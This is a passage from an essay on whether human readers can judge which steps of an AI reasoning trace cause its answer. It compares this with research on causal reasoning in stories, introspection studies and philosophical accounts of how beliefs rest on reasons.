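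Levy and colleagues' hints shift the estimate in the opposite direction, because neither the critics nor the probes had them. Most people got the house and download questions wrong even though the hints pointed to the correct options, so something else must explain those mistakes.

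## Would readers make the same mistakes about a person's reasoning?

People can't simulate how a language model would continue a text, but they have spent their lives predicting other people. If Levy and colleagues had used a student's written reasoning instead of a model's, readers might have scored better than 29%. They would probably still have overlooked facts that appear more than once, because that mistake seems to come from how people read any text. Mistakes about steps like "Okay, let's see." are more likely to be specific to AI, since a student who left those words out would presumably have written much the same solution.

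### How readers link the events in a story

In the 1980s, psychologists studied how readers connect the statements in simple stories. Tom Trabasso and Paul van den Broek (1985) divided stories into events and applied the but-for test, linking two events if the second wouldn't have happened in the story without the first. Fletcher and Bloom (1988), in *Causal Reasoning in the Comprehension of Simple Narrative Texts*, call this criterion "necessity in the circumstances".

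In one story Fletcher and Bloom used, a farmer wants a stubborn donkey to go into the barn and thinks a barking dog would frighten it in. The dog is too lazy to bark, and the cat refuses to scratch the dog. So the farmer drops a stone on the cat's tail, the angry cat scratches the dog, the dog barks, and the donkey jumps into the barn. The cat wouldn't have been angry without the stone, so those two events are linked.

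Trabasso and van den Broek found that people remembered an event better if it had more of these links, or if it lay on the causal chain from the story's opening to its outcome. O'Brien and Myers (1987) found in *The role of causal connections in the retrieval of text* that the number of causal paths to a statement also predicted how important people judged it. Fletcher and Bloom confirmed both memory findings with 48 students and eight stories.

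Parra and Radvansky (2026), in *Different kinds of causality in event cognition*, reanalyzed three studies of memory for short stories and novels, counting each event's causes and consequences separately. Memory for an event depended much more on how many consequences it had than on how many causes. They attribute this to readers thinking back to an earlier event whenever something follows from it, which strengthens their memory of it.

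If people read reasoning in the same way, a result that several later steps use should seem important to them. But a writer who uses a result several times often restates it, so deleting one copy may change nothing. Readers would therefore often pick steps that fail the deletion test, and they would do the same with the notes of a student who repeated herself as much as a model does.

Stories also suggest why readers might overlook the copies. To imagine that an event in a story didn't happen, we change the story's world, not its text. If the cat's anger were mentioned twice in the farmer story, a reader who wondered what would have happened otherwise would imagine a calm cat, not a story with one mention deleted. Someone who read the pens trace this way would imagine that nobody had worked out 3 × 4, which removes both steps 1 and 2, while the experimenter deletes only one of them. This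 is a conjecture, but it would explain the popular answer to the sheep question, and it doesn't depend on who wrote the text.

Redundancy itself isn't too hard for people to understand. Gerstenberg cites experiments in which children of six or seven correctly said that an outcome would still have happened without one of two sufficient causes. Adults who noticed both copies of a fact should easily make the same judgment.

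Memory limits may stop them from noticing. Fletcher and Bloom propose that readers can hold only a few ideas in mind, so they keep the one most likely to cause what happens next. In the simplest version, they keep the latest event that has a cause but no consequence so far. A reader who followed this rule could detect 61% of the causal links in the eight stories, or 70% if they also kept the character's current goal in mind. With an older rule, based on which statements mention the same people and things, the reader would detect 43%. Measures derived from Fletcher and Bloom's proposal accounted for 31% of the variation in what the students recalled.

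In the pens trace, a reader following the simplest version would drop "3 × 4 = 12" as soon as "So 12 pens are in boxes" followed from it. They would then credit step 2 with the target and not notice that step 1 could have supplied the same number. This probably matters more for someone who reads a long trace once than for Levy and colleagues' participants, who could look back at the text.

People also disagree about causes in ordinary stories. In *Predicting memory from the network structure of naturalistic events*, coders judged the causal links between events in movies. Their ratings of each event's centrality correlated with one another at only .34 on average, compared with .52 for a measure based on their descriptions of the events. So the low agreement that Lim and colleagues found about which steps of a trace matter may have nothing to do with AI.

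Even one reader may be inconsistent. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert reader labeled the role of each passage in three Sumerian myths, such as "disruption" or "return". When the same reader relabeled them weeks or months later, agreement with the earlier labels was only 0.17 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But this is a single reader, and naming a passage's role in a plot is a looser task than deciding what would have happened without it.

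The story research gives good reason to think that readers look for causal links in whatever they read, but it doesn't test how they treat redundant causes. Trabasso and van den Broek linked events by the but-for test, which leaves redundant causes out of their networks.

### What readers know about people

Readers might make different mistakes about a person's reasoning because simulating a system requires a model of it. In *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments about social agents*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg extended the simulation model from billiard balls to animated characters with goals. Their version replaces the laws of motion with the assumption that a character plans a route to its goal and occasionally stalls.

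In the first experiment, a character took either a red or a blue path to a star, with ten time steps to get there. Doors on the paths opened and closed at random. Fifty people rated whether the character had won or lost because of the path it took, and another 50 rated whether it would have won on the other path. The two sets of ratings matched closely (r = .96). A third group judged the character's chances before each round, and their ratings correlated only weakly with the causal ratings (r = .21). When judging causes, people evidently used what they had seen the doors do on the other path.

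Viewers could do this because they knew the character would have headed for the star on the other path. Readers similarly know that a student wants the right answer, remembers what she has just worked out, and would multiply 3 by 4 again if she lost the 12. A reader who thought about her this way would expect her to write "12 + 5 = 17" even if step 1 were lost, whether or not they had noticed the copy in step 2. The same reader might not know whether a language model can recover a number it hasn't written down. Readers might therefore be better at recognizing unwritten backups in people than in models.

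But familiarity with people can also lead readers to give redundant causes more credit. In one clip from Wu and colleagues' second experiment, a box was already blocking a red character's route when a blue one pushed another box into the red one's path. People thought the red character would probably have failed anyway, but they still said it failed because of the blue one, apparently because the blue one was so clearly trying to get in the way. Across the experiment's 24 clips, the counterfactual model's predictions correlated with causal ratings at .84, and adding judgments of intention raised the correlation to .96.

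A check of an earlier result looks just as deliberate. When a student writes "Let me make sure that's right" and repeats the calculation, readers may credit the check for her answer, although she'd have given the same answer without it. This shouldn't affect people who answer only the but-for question. But if some of Levy and colleagues' participants instead judged which step deserved credit, they might do so more often with a human author, whose intentions seem more real.

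It's also less obvious what to imagine when the system is a person. Gerstenberg notes that people could imagine someone having a different intention instead of removing them from the scene. For the student, we could imagine that she never had the thought or that she had it but didn't write it down, and these could easily lead to different answers.

Filler phrases are where I'd expect intuitions about people to fail most clearly when readers apply them to models.

 

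A reader of a student's notes would ignore "Okay, let's see." and would nearly always be right to. But text doesn't need a meaning to help a model. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 paper from New York University in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. That doesn't show that ordinary traces depend on filler, and the result on the one published test question that suggests they do may reflect a near tie between two sentences. Filler may sometimes help people too. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compares traces to words that people mumble to jog their memory, and a person interrupted while mumbling might also forget what they were thinking.

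### Is a reasoning trace a record of thought?

Whether readers should treat a model like a person depends partly on what traces are, which is disputed. Kambhampati's group stated its position in the title of a 2026 conference paper, "Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!" Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that a model does something between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the trace fills the model's context with text that makes a good answer more likely to come next, rather than describing how the model reaches that answer.

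In 2025, his lab found that replacing correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones didn't worsen a model's performance on a formal reasoning task. A model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace but still gave the right solution.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view. He told Quanta Magazine that the model that solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, "is reasoning like a human would." He also rejects an earlier critical study by Apple researchers, attributing its results to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

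Neither side's evidence settles the matter. Solving a famous problem shows that a model's method works, which Kambhampati doesn't deny, but a method can work without resembling a person's. The experiments with incorrect traces show only that a trace's meaning can be unimportant on one kind of task. The content of the steps did matter when Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane changed a name in a small model's trace, since the model usually went on to the wrong answer that followed from the new name.

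A step can make a difference on either view, but Bubeck and Kambhampati disagree about whether its meaning is a good guide to that difference. If Bubeck is right, readers can do fairly well by imagining a person who wrote the same words. If Kambhampati is right, this would often mislead them into mistakes about models that they wouldn't make about people.

Readers may imagine a person even when they know an AI wrote the text. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that people naturally anthropomorphize when they react to language. Levy and colleagues told all their participants that an AI had written the text, so their results can't show whether knowing this affected the participants' answers. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same trace and telling one group that a person wrote it and the other that an AI did. If both groups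 chose the same steps, their beliefs about the author probably didn't cause their errors.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) also tested, in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, whether a trace has to make sense to people to be useful to a model. They trained four small models on questions about which events happened at the same time, using DeepSeek-R1's traces, GPT-4o-mini's summaries or explanations of those traces, or correct traces that a program had built from the relevant facts. Three of the four models were most accurate when trained on R1's own traces.

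They then recruited 100 people and showed each of them five examples of one kind of text.

| Text | "I could follow each step" (out of 5) | Mental demand (higher is harder) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's traces | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summaries of the traces | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanations written afterward | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Correct traces built by a program | 4.84 | 2.31 |

R1's traces also got the lowest ratings for helping people understand why the model had reached its conclusion. The summaries and explanations got higher ratings, even though they can't have influenced R1's answer, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them afterwards.

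Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces to improve models and produce separate explanations for users. Their study doesn't show that people misjudge causes, because they asked participants for their impressions without testing them. It also doesn't show that R1's traces are meaningless. The traces' length and detail may make them both good for training and hard to read. We expect something similar with people, because a polished proof is easier to follow than a mathematician's scratch work, though the scratch work is usually closer to how the mathematician found the proof.

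### Nobody can delete a thought

To score readers' judgments about a person's reasoning, an experimenter would need to know which of the person's steps were causes. Deleting a step is a worse test of this for people than for models, because a student still remembers "3 × 4 = 12" after it is erased from her page, while a model keeps no memory of a deleted sentence. Deletion would work much better on the whiteboard solver in *State over Tokens*, who forgets everything every ten seconds.

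A possible substitute is to give many students the same unfinished notes, remove one line from half of the copies, and compare how the two groups continue. This would measure how much the line helps students in general, but not what it did for the student who wrote it, because she knew things she didn't put on the page. This problem is much smaller for a model, which can recompute its internal state from the text.

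The experimenter could also ask the student which steps mattered to her. *Telling More Than We Can Know*, by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), is the classic reason to distrust her answer. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favored the pair on the far right, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have had an effect.

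Another of their studies was close to a deletion test. People read an excerpt from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby, and some read a version without certain descriptive passages. Leaving the passages out made no detectable difference to how moving people found the excerpt. But people who had read the passages believed the descriptions had added to its effect, and people who hadn't read them predicted that they would.

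Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their own behavior, they often rely on the same common-sense theories about causes as an onlooker would. This would be a serious problem for a study that took its causal labels from the author. If the student and her readers shared a mistaken theory about which steps matter, they would agree with each other, and the readers would look accurate.

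Critics thought Nisbett and Wilson had overstated their case. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued in 1978 that the useful question is when people know the causes of their behavior, not whether they ever do. They also pointed out that participants in such experiments usually see only one version of the materials, so they lack the comparison the experimenter relies on. In 1980, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people's reports are much more trustworthy when they describe their thoughts as they work than when they explain their behavior afterward.

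Thinking aloud is the closest human equivalent of a reasoning trace, so Ericsson and Simon's point is encouraging for comparisons between the two. But their point concerns whether the report lists the person's thoughts accurately, and even a complete and accurate list may not show which thoughts affected later ones.

### Beliefs with more than one reason

Even if we could see everything in the student's mind, we would still have to decide which reasons her belief rests on when she has two good ones. Philosophers call the relation between a belief and the reasons it rests on the basing relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, they most often hold that a belief rests on the reasons that cause it.

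Suppose Ana believes a museum is closed on Mondays. She read it on the museum's website, and a friend also told her. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) calls one alternative to the causal analysis the dispositional account. Roughly, on this account, her belief rests on a reason if she would tend to revise it or give it up on losing that reason. If either source is enough to convince her, she would keep the belief after losing just one, so it seems to rest on neither. The but-for test has the same problem with overdetermination.

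Bondy also describes a doxastic account, on which a reason counts if it seems to Ana to be a good one. Both the website and the friend could then count, but the account would also count a reason that she recognizes as good and has never relied on.

The philosopher Marshall Swain kept the causal analysis but added that a belief can also rest on a reason that didn't cause it, if that reason would have caused it had the actual causes been missing and the person still held the belief. If Ana's belief came entirely from the website, it could still rest partly on her friend's remark. The equivalent in a reasoning trace would be crediting an unused backup. People don't do this with billiard balls, but it's more natural with beliefs, because someone who has to defend a belief will cite any good reason they have.

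The usual objection to Swain's condition is that it counts too many beliefs as reasons for other beliefs. Joseph Tolliver raised a problem of this kind in 1982 with a pendulum example. Suppose Ana measures a pendulum's length and uses it to calculate how long each swing takes. She could also have calculated the length from the time, so if she had somehow held both beliefs without measuring anything, her belief about the time might have caused her belief about the length. Swain's account then seems to imply that her belief about the length is based on a conclusion she drew from it. Traces contain many steps like this because models often check a result by working backward from it.

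Kevin McCain offers another way to keep the causal analysis. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, he uses an interventionist account of causation, which he believes avoids the problem of overdetermination. Interventionists define causes by what would happen if we set some factors ourselves. We could therefore suppose that Ana's friend had said nothing and ask whether Ana's belief would then depend on the website. Halpern and Pearl apply essentially the same remedy to Suzy and Billy, and it can count both of Ana's sources as reasons for her belief.

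So a reader who named the website as a reason for Ana's belief would be right on McCain's account and wrong on the dispositional one. Levy and colleagues avoid this dispute by asking only what the model would write if one step were missing. An experimenter could ask the same question about Ana but could not check the answer.
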